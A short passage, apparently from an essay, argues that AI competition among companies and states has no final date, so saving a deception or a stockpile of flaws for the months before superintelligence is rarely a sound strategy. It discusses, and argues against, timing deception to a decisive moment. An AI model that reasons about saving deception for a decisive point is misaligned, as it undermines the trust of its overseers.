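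Competition in AI has no such date. A company that wins customers one year must win them again the next, and a state that gains a military advantage still faces the same rivals afterwards. Some people expect competition to effectively end when one side builds superintelligence and nobody can catch up. Someone sure of that outcome and its date might have reason to save a deception or a stockpile of flaws for the last months. But forecasters disagree about the date by decades, and most hoarded flaws would not last that long.
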